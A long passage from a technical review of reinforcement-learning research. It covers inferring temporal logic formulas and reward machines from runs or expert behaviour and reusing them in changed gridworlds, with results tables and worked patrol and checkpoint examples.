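Xu and Topcu compared four learners in the target, with ten runs each.

| What the learner remembers | Starting values | Mean episodes to the optimal policy | Same, plus 10,000 episodes of data collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| the last five states | fresh | 834,590 | not applicable |
| stages and clocks of a looser formula | fresh | not reached in 2 million | not reached |
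| stages and clocks of the inferred formula | fresh | 13,850 | 23,850 |
| stages and clocks of the inferred formula | copied from the source | 2,220 | 12,220 |

The reduction from 834,590 to 13,850, a factor of about 60, is the largest in the table, but hardly any of it comes from transfer. A learner that had never seen the source could have collected the same target runs and fitted a formula to them. The comparison also favors the formula, because a memory of five states contains no clock and, soon after the robot leaves green, no longer shows whether the robot stayed long enough.

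Copying the values reduced the count from 13,850 episodes to 2,220, a factor of about six. These counts can't include the data collection phase, which alone took 10,000 episodes. Both learners needed that phase because both depend on a formula fitted to target runs. Including it brings the totals to 23,850 and 12,220, so copying the values reduces the number of episodes in the target by about half.

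The warm start requires another 10,000 episodes of data collection in the source, plus however many the robot needed to learn the source task with its automaton, which the paper does not report. If learning the source task took as long as learning the target task, learning both would take more episodes than learning the target task directly. The method is worthwhile for a robot that has already learned the source task for other reasons, or that will reuse the learned values in several targets.

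Ten runs per learner are enough to establish differences this large for one pair of grids. However, the paper reports only one inferred formula for each task, so the runs measure how much Q-learning varies between attempts but not how often the inference would succeed. The inference had only 19 good runs to learn from, so a second round of data collection might well have produced a different formula.

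### A larger grid and an early lead that disappears

The conference version of *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning* contains only this first case. The longer version adds a second case, in which the target grid is larger than the source grid.

In the 5-by-5 source gridworld, a run lasts at most 25 time units, and the robot earns a reward of 100 for each unit it spends in either of two green regions. It must also return to a blue region at least once every 8 units. If it doesn't, the run ends with a reward of −800. The 7-by-7 target gridworld has four green regions and two blue ones. Runs there last at most 40 time units, and the robot must return to the same blue region at least once every 10 units.

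Xu and Topcu labeled these runs by length rather than reward. They counted a run as good if it lasted at least 20 steps, because a long run means that the robot obeyed the rule for a long time. This is sensible, but it also gives the learner a hint, since they already knew what the formula should be about. Of the 1,000 runs collected in each environment, 22 in the source and 34 in the target were good.

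The inferred source formula requires the robot to visit the blue region at least once in every 8 time units. The target formula joins two copies of this template with "or", so the robot must either visit the first blue region at least once in every 10 time units or visit the second that often. All three inferred regions were exactly right. Before each target episode, a simple heuristic, such as choosing the nearer blue region, determines which copy the robot follows.

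With the inferred formula, the learner first scored above 1,000 after an average of 1,540 episodes. With copied values as well, it took 610, which again can't include the 1,000 episodes of data collection. Adding those to both averages gives 2,540 and 1,610. Both learners took about 6,000 episodes to converge to the optimal policy, so the copied values sped up early learning but not convergence. The learner with a five-state memory didn't converge within 2 million episodes.

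The lead may not have lasted because the formula covers only the blue regions, while most of the reward depends on the green ones. The copied values contain what the robot learned about the source's two green regions, and these can't correspond to the target's four. The clocks may have added to the problem. Source runs end at 25 units, so if the source clocks stop there too, every later moment in the target gets values from the end of a source run, when there was almost no reward left to earn.

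### The looser formula that never reached the optimum

The looser formula in the first case has the same template and comes from the same target runs as the stricter one, but Xu and Topcu fitted it without the bonus for informativeness. It requires the robot to reach the green region between steps 1 and 18 and stay there for 4 time units, then reach the yellow region between steps 24 and 40. Its green region is correct. Its yellow region spans 0 to 8 horizontally and 0 to 2 vertically, compared with 4 to 7 and 1 to 2 in the stricter formula.

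These errors look small, with the stay one unit too short and one rectangle too wide. The learner with this formula did better than the one with a five-state memory over the first 50,000 episodes, but it did not reach the optimum within 2 million. Xu and Topcu attribute this to the formula, which they say "is not sufficiently informative".

Suppose two robots, in separate runs, enter green at step 10. One leaves after 4 units, which is too early, and the other leaves after 5. At step 20 both are on the same tile on their way to yellow. The looser automaton has moved both to the stage after green, with identical clock readings, so the learner treats them as in the same state. But if both reach yellow, the one that left early gets −10 and the other gets 100.

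The learner can store only one value for the two situations. Xu and Topcu set the learning rate to 0.8, so each new result replaces 80% of the old estimate. An estimate of 100 drops to 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−10) = 12 after a single failure, then rises to 82.4 after the next success. The estimate could keep swinging like this as long as the robot mixes the two kinds of run. The wide yellow region has a similar effect, because the automaton reaches its final stage as soon as the robot enters the strip, even if the robot has not been in the real yellow region.

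The robot could still behave well with this memory by staying in green one unit longer than the automaton requires, then going to the real yellow region and waiting there until the end. The problem is more likely that the learner can't find or keep such a policy while its estimates mix up successes and failures.

The stricter formula was also imperfect, since its yellow region was slightly off, but the learner that used it converged in 13,850 episodes. The size of an error therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it harms learning. An error matters if it merges histories that lead to different rewards, but an error on tiles the robot seldom visits may have no effect. The study didn't vary the short stay and the wide region separately, so it doesn't show which was more harmful.

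More worryingly, the labelled runs did so little to distinguish the two formulas that a bonus worth less than one correctly classified run determined whether the memory was useful. The runs that separate the formulas are near misses, such as a stay of 4 units followed by a visit to yellow. A robot that succeeds 19 times in 10,000 probably doesn't produce many of these, and the learner's sample included only 200 of the 9,981 failures, or 2%. If 50 of the failures had been near misses, the sample would have contained one on average. Using all the failures would have been an obvious improvement.

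In the second case, without the bonus, the first copy of the template got a single wide region covering both blue regions and the gap between them. A robot that alternates between the two blue regions every 7 steps satisfies this formula but breaks the real rule, because 14 steps pass between its visits to each one. The automaton keeps resetting its clock even though the robot is going to incur a penalty of 800. This learner also didn't converge within 2 million episodes.

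The false fork-and-spoon rule at the dinner table was too strict, but a robot could follow it and still set the table correctly. A robot that planned directly from the looser formula here could leave green too early and stop at the wrong end of the strip, yet still satisfy the formula.

### Separating the formula from the copied values

Xu and Topcu noted that formulas inferred from early attempts can be incomplete or biased, and proposed alternating between inference and learning. Two later papers co-authored by Xu do this. *Mining Causal Signal Temporal Logic Formulas for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Partovi Aria and Xu, 2025) combines reinforcement learning with the search for timed formulas. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) infers an untimed automaton for a hidden sequence of events that permanently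 changes how the environment behaves. Its learner builds a new automaton whenever a run contradicts the current one, so it can correct mistakes like the looser formula.

Each new automaton needs starting values, and Corazza and colleagues compared two ways of handling them, with 50 runs per method. The learner either copied values from the old automaton to the new one or discarded them and restarted its exploration. Over the first 100,000 steps, copying raised the average score by 15.5 points in a gridworld about medical treatment and by 4.5 points in a traffic-light task. The final scores were almost the same, at 83.6 with copying and 83.5 without in the gridworld, and 64.2 and 64.0 in the traffic task.

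Corazza and colleagues also prove that once the automaton is correct, Q-learning reaches the optimum from any starting values, given enough exploration and suitable learning rates. This fits Xu and Topcu's second case, where the copied values helped the robot early in training but did not help it finish learning sooner. However, Corazza and colleagues copied values between successive guesses about one task in one environment, which is easier than copying them to a new map.

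Their traffic task also shows that a learned automaton can contain errors that don't affect its performance in the source environment. All 50 learners ended with an automaton that was correct on every run that could continue. Any differences from the true automaton involved only sequences with two "advance" actions in a row, which end the episode immediately. The same automata could give wrong answers in a target environment that allowed two advances in a row.

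None of these studies copied values to a new environment without a formula. For Xu and Topcu's first case, a simple baseline would shift the source's values so that the two green regions coincide, ignoring stages and clocks. If that learner had also needed far fewer episodes, the formula would explain less of the warm start's benefit. Such a baseline matters because copying can also do harm. *Automaton Distillation* (2023) warns that some ways of transferring knowledge through automata can cause negative transfer, in which knowledge from the source makes learning in the target worse.

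Its own method, as *LANTERN* (2026) describes it, combines the source values for each transition of the automaton into a single number, so it doesn't have to match individual positions. The learner in the target receives an extra reward based on that number when it makes the same transition. In the mug task, the robot would learn from the transfer that picking up the mug is worth a lot, but not which way to walk. This loses some of the detail that Xu and Topcu's robot inherited, but it avoids giving a robot 5 units from yellow the values of one that is nearly there.

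## Reward machines learned by trial and error and reused with more objects

Corazza and colleagues replace an automaton whenever a run contradicts it, an idea they took from earlier work on reward machines. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a learner that infers the reward machine while it learns how to act. It needs no demonstrations, but it has to find the rule that connects the labels and rewards it gets from the environment.

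In 2025, Ardon and colleagues used a similar loop to learn a reward machine in a grid with two yellow checkpoints, then reused it in grids with four and six. Few other experiments have reused a learned reward machine in a changed environment.

### Guess a machine, act on it, repair it

Xu and colleagues' method repeats four steps:

1. The robot runs an episode with the current machine. It keeps a separate table of values for each machine state and picks its actions from the table for the state it is in.
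2. The learner compares the rewards in that episode with the rewards the machine predicts for the same labels.
3. If they differ, it stores the episode as a counterexample.
4. It finds the smallest machine that predicts the right rewards on every stored episode, and the robot continues with that one.

Each move in the first step updates the tables of all the machine states, because the machine determines what reward the same move would have earned in each state. The robot therefore learns to reach the desk with the mug while it is still looking for the mug.

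Suppose the first guess for the mug task without the puddles is a machine with one state that always gives a reward of 0. The robot then happens to succeed: it starts at the desk, crosses the corridor, picks up the mug and crosses back to the desk, where it gets a reward of 1. A one-state machine can't fit this episode, because it would have to give both 0 and 1 for *desk*.

Two states are enough, but several two-state machines fit the first episode. One changes state when the robot picks up the mug. Another changes state when the robot enters the corridor, so it predicts a reward for leaving the desk and coming straight back. If the learner picks this one, the robot will eventually make that short trip and get no reward, which gives the learner a second counterexample. The machine that changes state at the mug fits both episodes. If the learner picks a different machine that also fits both,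 later episodes test it in the same way.

This is an advantage over learning from demonstrations alone. Chou and colleagues' learner had to look for a more efficient route to rule out a wrong formula, whereas here the robot acts on a wrong reward machine and corrects it using feedback from the environment.

To find the smallest machine, Xu and colleagues write a formula in propositional logic that can be made true exactly when some machine with k states fits all the counterexamples. They start with k = 1 and increase k by one each time, using a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make such a formula true. This problem is NP-complete, so the solver can become very slow. For their experiments, they used a faster method that may miss the smallest machine. It builds a tree with one branch per counterexample and merges states as long as the result still fits.

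Xu and colleagues prove that the exact version almost surely ends with an optimal policy and a machine that is right on every label sequence the environment allows. The proof requires episodes of at least 2^(M+1) · (A + 1) − 1 steps, where M is the number of environment states and A the number of states in the true machine. For a 108-cell office and a four-state machine, that is more than 10³³ steps. Corazza and colleagues give a much smaller bound. If the guessed machine and the true one disagree on any possible label sequence, they disagree on one no longer than the number of environment states times the number of states in each machine. If the guessed machine also has four states, this is 108 × 4 × 4 = 1,728. Xu and colleagues' office episodes lasted 1,000 steps.

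As in Corazza and colleagues' traffic task, the learned machine can still be wrong about sequences that are impossible on the source map. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, a simulated car had to reach a destination while obeying right-of-way rules. The machine they show from a typical run differs from the true one, although the two agree on every sequence possible on that road map.

### A transfer step within a single task

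When a new machine replaces the old one, the learner looks for equivalent states in the two, meaning states from which both machines would give the same rewards for every future label sequence. It copies the values from the old state to the new one, so the robot doesn't have to relearn them. Xu and colleagues call this step transfer.

This step, like the copying that Corazza and colleagues tested, connects successive guesses about one task on one map. Xu and colleagues prove that equivalent states have the same optimal values, but only for machines that describe rewards in the same environment. They leave transfer between tasks to future work.

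They compared the method with two baselines, using ten runs each. One was Q-learning with a record of which labels had occurred so far. The other was a hierarchical learner that treated reaching each label as a subtask.

| Scenario | Steps to an optimal policy with the inferred machine | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| driving | within 100,000 | near-zero reward for up to 2 million steps |
| office, four tasks | within 150,000 | 60% of the optimal reward within 200,000 steps |
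| Minecraft-like grid, four tasks | within 400,000 | 50% of the optimal reward within 600,000 steps |

The driving result is the most striking, but the first baseline's memory was unsuited to this task. On an ordinary road, the car must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection. The baseline's record of whether the car has ever stopped does not change after the first stop, so it can't help at the second intersection. The experiments are good evidence that an inferred machine provides useful memory, but they do not test whether it works in other environments.

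In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020), Xu, Wu and colleagues had the learner choose label sequences whose rewards would resolve uncertainties about the reward machine. The robot then tries to produce those sequences. In the office and Minecraft-like worlds, this approach reached an optimal policy at least 88.8% faster than the baselines, which included the 2019 method. The robot can still find the rewards only for sequences it can produce on its own map.

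### One automaton for a hundred office grids

Learning on many maps at once is another way to expose mistakes. Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues learned subgoal automata this way in *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Subgoal automata are reward machines that give a reward of 1 on reaching an accepting state and 0 otherwise, with a rejecting state for failure. The robot had to deliver coffee to an office, deliver both coffee and mail, or visit four places in order, all without stepping on decorations.

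The experiments used 100 grids with the same size and walls but random positions for the objects and the robot. The robot ran one episode on each grid in turn, up to 20,000 per grid. The learner kept one automaton for all the grids and refitted it whenever an episode contradicted it. People supplied the labels, and a logic-programming system searched for the smallest automaton.

Learning the final automaton for the coffee task took an average of 6.6 counterexamples. Each counterexample comes from one grid, so on average at least 93 of the 100 grids contributed none, and the automaton still fitted what the robot did there. The task with coffee and mail took an average of 34.5, so at least 65 grids contributed none. This is indirect evidence that the automata generalised to layouts that were not used to correct them. A direct test would have required holding some grids back until the end.

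The grids shared only the automaton. The robot kept a separate table of values for each combination of grid and automaton state, so what it learned about walking to the coffee machine in one grid didn't help it in the next.

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the work, shows why one grid may not be enough. In one example, the robot can't reach the office without passing the coffee, so the smallest automaton that fits the grid only requires it to reach the office. That automaton always works on this grid, but on most others it would send the robot to the office without coffee. Chou and colleagues' floor plan hid the order of two stops in a similar way.

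A person who knows the task can easily choose grids that prevent this. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues estimate that, if there are no dead ends, one well-chosen grid for each way of completing the task would be enough. They used 50 random grids instead, to avoid building the answer into the training set. Someone who doesn't yet know the task would also have to use random grids.

Their hierarchical version of the learner also keeps some of the robot's skills when the automaton changes. It stores a policy for each subgoal and reuses it if the same subgoal appears in the next automaton. For a new subgoal, it starts from the policy for the most similar old one. It measures similarity by the labels that both subgoals require. Also counting the labels that both forbid could lead to negative transfer, because forbidden labels mostly serve to keep two transitions from applying at once and give little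 information about where the robot should go.

### Naming checkpoints or quantifying over them

All these automata use a fixed list of labels, which is the limitation that Ardon and colleagues set out to remove.

Their example is the task "visit all the yellow checkpoints, then go to the goal". With two yellow checkpoints, 0 and 1, a reward machine with a separate label for each needs four states, for having visited neither, only 0, only 1, or both. If a third yellow checkpoint appears, this machine still sends the robot to the goal after the first two, and more training in the new grid would not help.

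Ardon and colleagues replace the names with conditions from first-order logic, which can refer to properties of objects and quantify over them. They call the result a First-Order Reward Machine. The condition for leaving its first state is ∀X yellow(X), or "every yellow checkpoint", and the condition for leaving its second is *goal*. The number of checkpoints doesn't appear in the machine.

The difference in size grows quickly, as a count of the states before the accepting one and the transitions between them shows:

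| Yellow checkpoints | States, naming each checkpoint | Transitions, naming each checkpoint | States, with "every yellow" | Transitions, with "every yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 33 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 64 | 193 | 2 | 2 |

A robot rarely steps on all the yellow checkpoints at once, so "every yellow" can't be checked from a single observation. The machine instead keeps a buffer of everything the robot has observed since the machine entered its current state, and the "every" condition holds once all the yellow checkpoints are in the buffer. A "some" condition, such as "some blue checkpoint", depends only on the latest observation. The buffer empties whenever the machine changes state, so yellow checkpoints passed in an earlier state don't count.

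With the buffer, the policy rather than the machine has to handle the 64 combinations for six checkpoints. The policy receives an extra yes-or-no input for each yellow checkpoint, showing whether the robot has visited it. The machine stays the same when the number of checkpoints changes, but the policy for collecting them has a harder problem to solve.

A condition that uses "every" also needs a list of the objects it covers. During learning, the method builds its list of objects and colours from the robot's observations. If the list for a new grid included only three of the grid's four yellow checkpoints, the condition would become true too early.

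#### Why the learner prefers "every yellow"

The learner starts by exploring at random and infers its first machine after the first successful run. It then refits the machine whenever a successful run doesn't reach the accepting state or an unsuccessful one does. It uses the same logic-programming system as Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, but with a larger set of possible transition conditions. A condition can refer to a particular object, or to "some" or "every" object of a given colour, and any of these can be negated.

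In a grid with two yellow checkpoints, "visit every yellow checkpoint" and "visit checkpoints 0 and 1" accept exactly the same runs, so the robot can't distinguish them however long it explores. The learner returns the version with "every" because it makes the machine smaller, and this happens to be what the experimenters meant. If they had meant only those two checkpoints, the learner would probably have returned the same machine, which would have sent the robot on needless detours in a grid with more yellow checkpoints.

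So the language and the preference for small machines determine how the task generalises to new objects. This bias is sensible because people often describe tasks by type of object, but it is still an assumption about the task, and success in the source grid doesn't confirm it. The learner could test it by training on grids with different numbers of yellow checkpoints.

### Three tasks and a time-out

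Ardon and colleagues compared their learner with the propositional learner from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, which has to name each object. The labelling function supplies each checkpoint's number and colour. The table gives the time each learner took to infer the correct machine in its final round of fitting, with a one-hour limit.

| Task | Naming each object | First-order conditions |
|---|---|---|
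| visit all yellow checkpoints, then the goal | 16.3 seconds | 1.0 second |
| visit any green checkpoint except number 12, then the goal, and never touch lava | 0.6 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| visit any blue checkpoint, then all yellow ones, then number 7, then the goal | timed out | 12.8 seconds |

The size of the machine explains most of this pattern. Ardon and colleagues' formula gives 20 possible connections between states for a machine with four states besides the accepting and rejecting ones, and 6 for a machine with two. The learner must also choose conditions for each connection. In the green task, both kinds of machine have the same number of states, and the times are nearly equal. In the last task, the propositional machine has only two more states than the first-order one but twice as many transitions, which was enough to exceed the limit.

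The green task is a useful check because colour alone doesn't describe it. The learner had to combine a general condition with an exception for one numbered checkpoint, and it did. The last task also requires a specific checkpoint. Its machine would handle extra blue or yellow checkpoints, but the robot could not complete the task on a grid without a number 7.

The smaller machine also helped the robot learn to act. On the yellow task, the robot with the first-order learner reached an optimal policy much sooner than the one with the propositional learner, and almost as soon as a robot that had the correct machine from the start. A standard policy-learning method without a machine failed on this task. A version with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations, soon earned a high return but didn't find the optimal policy.

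### From two yellow checkpoints to four and six

To test transfer, Ardon and colleagues reused the reward machine and policies from the yellow task on grids with four and six yellow checkpoints. Their method trains a separate policy for each machine state, in this case one for visiting all the yellow checkpoints and one for going to the goal. They trained the checkpoint policy further and left the goal policy unchanged.

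In both new grids, the robot learned the task considerably faster than a robot that had to learn the machine and both policies from scratch. The inferred machine was correct in both grids without any change, which is direct evidence that a learned specification can stay valid when the number of objects changes. A machine that named checkpoints 0 and 1 could not have been correct in both. Because the inferred machine supplies the reward that trains the policies, it could in principle guide learning even in a grid that provides no reward.

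The faster learning is harder to attribute to the machine. In a second version of the test, Ardon and colleagues transferred the same machine and policies but continued training both policies. Learning was still reasonably faster with four checkpoints, but only marginally faster with six. The two versions differ only in whether the policy for going to the goal kept changing, so with six checkpoints, most of the speedup depended on keeping that policy fixed.

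Ardon and colleagues treat the choice of which policies to retrain as prior knowledge. The reward machine could probably help automate this choice. The set of yellow checkpoints has changed and the goal has not, so only the policy for the "every yellow" condition has a different task. This reasoning holds only if the walls and the goal stay where they were. If the goal moved, the condition would still be *goal*, but the old policy for reaching it could fail.

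Testing a robot with the transferred machine but untrained policies would have shown how much computation and exploration the machine alone saves. It would save little computation, because inferring the machine for two checkpoints took about a second. It could save much more exploration, because a robot without a machine explores at random until it first completes the task, and a random walk rarely visits six particular checkpoints before the goal.

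#### A correct machine with a policy that fails

Ardon and colleagues also tried the transfer with a single policy for the whole machine, which took the current machine state as input. This policy failed in the new grids even though it used the same correct machine, so a valid specification is not enough for a robot to succeed in a new environment.

They attribute the difference to the separate policies, which allow the robot to relearn one part of the task and keep the rest. This is plausible, but only the separate policies received a list of the checkpoints the robot had already visited. The single policy relied on a recurrent layer for memory, and it may have failed because that layer did not reliably retain which checkpoints the robot had visited. Giving the single policy the same list would have tested this.

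Another limitation is that the source and target grids differed only in their number of yellow checkpoints. They all belonged to one family, and their colours were already labelled. The main test used learning from scratch as its baseline, so the experiment doesn't compare the reward machine with a learned reward function or with a network trained on grids with varying numbers of checkpoints. Such a network might also learn to visit whatever is yellow.

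### Machines that read coordinates

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, criticise First-Order Reward Machines for relying on a labelling function and for having been demonstrated only in small, discrete worlds. Their machines read the robot's state directly. A transition applies when the state lies inside a box, such as 5 ≤ x < 6 and 5 ≤ y < 6. The learner infers the sides of the boxes along with the structure of the machine, using the same loop of counterexamples and refitting as Xu and colleagues' method.

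In a discrete office, the learner found a machine equivalent to the true one on every possible run, and the robot reached an optimal policy. In a continuous office and a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard hill-driving control problem, the learned policies were good but not optimal. For one transition in the continuous office, the sides of the learned box were within about 0.002 of their true positions.

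This avoids writing a labelling function, but the machine then applies to only one map, like any specification written in terms of raw states. The machine's structure could still serve as a template, with new boxes for each office. Krug and Neider evaluate their policies in the environments where the robot learned them.

Other recent learning methods relax different assumptions. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* learns without observing the reward, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* allows for noisy labels. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) infers a second automaton for hidden changes in the environment, such as a passage that is open only after certain events. Keeping the two automata separate could help with transfer, because the passages stay the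 same when only the task changes. One experiment uses a random 25-by-25 grid and counts the states in the inferred automaton to measure how compact it is.

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) uses three office grids, from the familiar 12-by-9 layout to a 15-by-15 maze, with five reward machines of increasing difficulty, and reports results for each configuration separately. These maps could be used for a broader transfer test, in which a machine learned in the small office is reused in the maze. Ardon and colleagues did not test this kind of layout change.

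## Reward machines recovered from an expert's behaviour

The learners in the previous section mostly saw a reward after each step, so a wrong machine eventually predicted a wrong reward. Someone watching an expert, such as a guard on patrol, sees no rewards. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) uses a form of inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward machine from the expert's actions alone.

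The learner receives the map, the dynamics, the label of every state and an upper limit on the number of machine states. It also receives the probability of each expert action in each state after each possible sequence of labels, up to some length. It doesn't receive the rewards or the current machine state.

The expert maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, so it takes every action with nonzero probability and eventually produces every label sequence the map allows. The learner gets much more information from this than from a few good demonstrations, because it also observes what the expert does after a mistake.

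### Different choices in the same hallway

Suppose a robot patrols two rooms, A and B, with a one-cell hallway H between them. It must move at every step, and it gets a reward of 1 whenever it arrives in the room it didn't visit last. Each room has one exit, so the robot has a choice only in the hallway.

Let V be the value of standing in the hallway and γ the discount factor. Going on to the other room is worth 1 + γ²V, because the robot receives a reward of 1 and is back in the hallway two steps later. Turning back is worth γ²V. If the bonus for varied behaviour has a weight of 1, the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Since the two values differ by 1, the expert goes on with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, for any γ.

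The expert in the hallway heads for B 73% of the time if it has come from A, but 27% of the time if it has come from B. An expert without memory would act the same way in both cases, so the label sequences "A, H" and "A, H, B, H" must lead to different machine states. Identical behaviour after two sequences wouldn't prove that they lead to the same state, since an expert can behave identically in different machine states.

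Shehab and colleagues turn this observation into an algorithm:

1. Collect all pairs of label sequences after which the expert acts differently in the same environment state.
2. Use a SAT solver, as Xu and colleagues did, to find the smallest machine that fits, which here means one that sends the two sequences in every pair to different machine states.
3. Use ordinary IRL to find rewards for its transitions that make the expert's behaviour optimal.

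For the two-room patrol, the search stops at two machine states. The solver can also apply a non-stuttering rule, under which a label that moves the machine into a state can't move it out again. This rule suits tasks where the time spent at each stage doesn't matter.

The authors prove that label sequences of length N·k² are always long enough, where N is the number of environment states and k is the limit on machine states. This bound has the same form as Corazza and colleagues'. When the true machine and the learned one run side by side, each step combines an environment state with a state from each machine, so there are at most N·k² different combinations. A longer sequence must repeat one of them, and cutting out the loop between the repeats doesn't change where the sequence ends. Any disagreement in a long sequence therefore also appears in a short one. For the two-room patrol, the bound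 is 3 × 2² = 12.

### Two machines that agree on one map

The theorem guarantees a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one on the source map, meaning that the optimal policies for the two machines choose actions with the same probabilities after every label sequence possible on that map. The two machines can still behave differently on another map.

Take two machines for the patrol, each with the states "A next" and "B next". Both give a reward of 1 when the robot arrives in the room named by the current state, and both start in "A next". They differ in when they change state:

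- The first machine changes on arrival. Room A moves it to "B next", room B moves it to "A next", and the hallway has no effect.
- The second machine changes in the hallway. Each step into a hallway cell switches it to the other state, while room A puts it in "A next" and room B puts it in "B next".

On the source map, the robot always crosses exactly one hallway cell between rooms, so the difference has no effect. It could have an effect if the hallway were two cells long.

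| Hallway | Labels | Rewards from the first machine | Rewards from the second machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| one cell | A, H, B, H, A | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| two cells | A, H, H, B, H, H, A | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the longer hallway, the second machine switches twice, so it is in "A next" when the robot reaches B. After the first step, no route earns any reward, even if the robot turns back, so a robot trained on this machine would wander at random.

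Both machines have two states, so preferring the smaller one doesn't decide between them. The non-stuttering rule does, because it forbids a label that switches the machine back and forth. But the rule is an assumption about the task, and the expert's behaviour on the source map provides no evidence for it.

A second ambiguity remains even when all the transitions are right. If the first machine also gave a reward of 2 for each step into the hallway, the robot's choices on the source map wouldn't change, because it enters the hallway at every second step whatever it does. They would change on a map that keeps the short hallway and adds a door leading directly from A to B. With the original rewards, the robot earns 1 per step through the door and 0.5 through the hallway, so it uses the door. The added reward raises the hallway earnings to 1.5 per step, so the robot ignores the door.

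This is the same ambiguity found in IRL, here in the rewards on the machine's transitions. Neither the non-stuttering rule nor a preference for small machines removes it, but a source map with more options might. If the robot could wait, an expert with the added reward would linger in the hallway, while one without it would have no reason to.

Another remedy is to restrict the rewards by hand. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2022), people design the machine, leave some of its values blank and state constraints on them, for example that one value is at least as large as all the others. The method learns the blank values from human demonstrations. In the patrol, requiring that nothing earns more than arriving in the next room would limit the hallway reward to at most 1, and at exactly 1 the two routes are equally good. But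 people have to write the machine's structure, which Shehab and colleagues' method infers.

### Patrols and block stacking

Shehab and colleagues tested their method on two grids and two block-stacking tasks. For each, they computed the expert's exact action probabilities, so the learner didn't have to estimate them from a limited number of runs. The fourth column gives their N·k² bound for each task.

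| Task | Environment states | Longest label sequence used | Length that guarantees recovery | Pairs with different behaviour | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patrol rooms A, B, C and D in order | 16 | 6 | 256 | 7,264 | 6 |
| the same, with a hallway between the rooms | 9 | 9 | 144 | 241,435 | the true one, up to renaming |
| stack three blocks in arrangements a, b and c in order | 60 | 9 | 540 | 31,656 | 2 |
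| make arrangement a, then b, without passing through d | 60 | 8 | 960 | 24,763 | over 1,000 |

In the first three tasks, the machines that fit differ only in the names of their states, so the learner recovered the true structure, using sequences far shorter than the guarantee requires. The solver took less than three seconds on each of the four tasks. Non-stuttering cut the number of pairs in the first patrol from 168,341 to 7,264.

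The hallway made the task harder to infer because it lengthened the shortest label sequence that reaches the last machine state from "A, B, C" to "A, H, B, H, C". The learner therefore needs longer sequences to detect the same change in behaviour.

In the fourth task, the robot receives a reward of 1 per step for ever once it succeeds. If it passes through d, it receives 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases, its later actions don't affect its reward, so the expert acts at random. The learner therefore can't distinguish success from failure by watching the expert's later actions. With the limit lowered from four machine states to three, the learner found a smaller machine that also fits, in which the two outcomes share a final state.

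The smaller machine can still make the robot prefer success. At the discount factor of 0.9 used here, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 10, so the machine could give a single reward of 10 on success and 0.2 for passing through d. But reaching its final state no longer shows that the robot did the task, so the machine can't serve as a yes-or-no specification. The right size for the single reward also depends on the discount factor. At 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step totals only 2, so a robot still offered 10 might attempt a difficult stack that it should now skip.

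The paper recovers a separate machine for each task and doesn't use any of them on another map. The two patrol grids would have been a natural pair for such a test, but the hallway version adds a label, H, that the first grid lacks. In the hallway's true machine, H leaves every state unchanged. Someone reusing the first grid's machine would have to add that rule by hand.

The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025), extends the theory to a finite set of demonstrations. It also adds examples with a robot arm in a continuous state space and with data from real mice.

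### Recovering the labels as well

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (April 2026), by the same three authors, also removes the labels. The learner knows how the expert acts after each sequence of states, such as a particular path through numbered cells. It has to work out both the machine and which cells share a label. The same N·k² bound applies, but to sequences of states.

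In a 4-by-4 warehouse, the expert repeatedly visits a pickup cell and then a drop-off cell while avoiding four dangerous cells. With paths of up to nine states, the learner recovered the true machine up to renaming. It gave separate labels to the pickup, the drop-off and the dangerous area, and a single label to all the other cells. It also recovered the machine and labels, also up to renaming, for a patrol of four rooms in another 4-by-4 grid.

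The amount of data grows quickly because there are many more paths than label sequences. An active version of the learner therefore chooses which paths to compare. It starts from short paths, samples the labelled machines that fit them, and looks for two longer paths that half of the sampled machines send to the same machine state and the other half send to different ones. It then checks how the expert acts after each path. If the behaviour differs, the machines that send both paths to the same state are ruled out. If the behaviour is the same, no machines are ruled out, because the expert may behave identically in two machine states.

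For the patrol, the active version needed longer paths but far fewer of them:

| | All paths | Chosen paths |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path | 9 | 13 |
| Number of paths | 382,000 | 10,300 |
| Pairs with different behaviour | 414 million | 292,000 |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.76 GB | 0.147 GB |
| Mean running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

In 30 trials with samples of 200 machines, 96.6% ended with only the true solution and its renamings. Choosing the paths at random still left an average of 378 candidates at the same length. In the warehouse, all 15 trials with samples of 100 machines succeeded by length 12, while random choices led to no real progress by length 20.

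The paper suggests that the search could stop earlier, as soon as all the remaining candidates are policy-equivalent. This would be enough to reproduce the expert's behaviour on the source map, but it is risky for transfer. The two hallway machines are policy-equivalent on the short hallway, so a learner that stopped there might return either. It would be safer to keep all the remaining candidates and use them to choose the next map on which to watch the expert.

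The paper also includes a second patrol map, whose rooms have irregular shapes like Tetris pieces. The learner again recovered the labels perfectly, this time from the expert's behaviour on the second map. This shows that inference works with more than one room shape, but it doesn't test whether a reward machine inferred on the first map works on the second.

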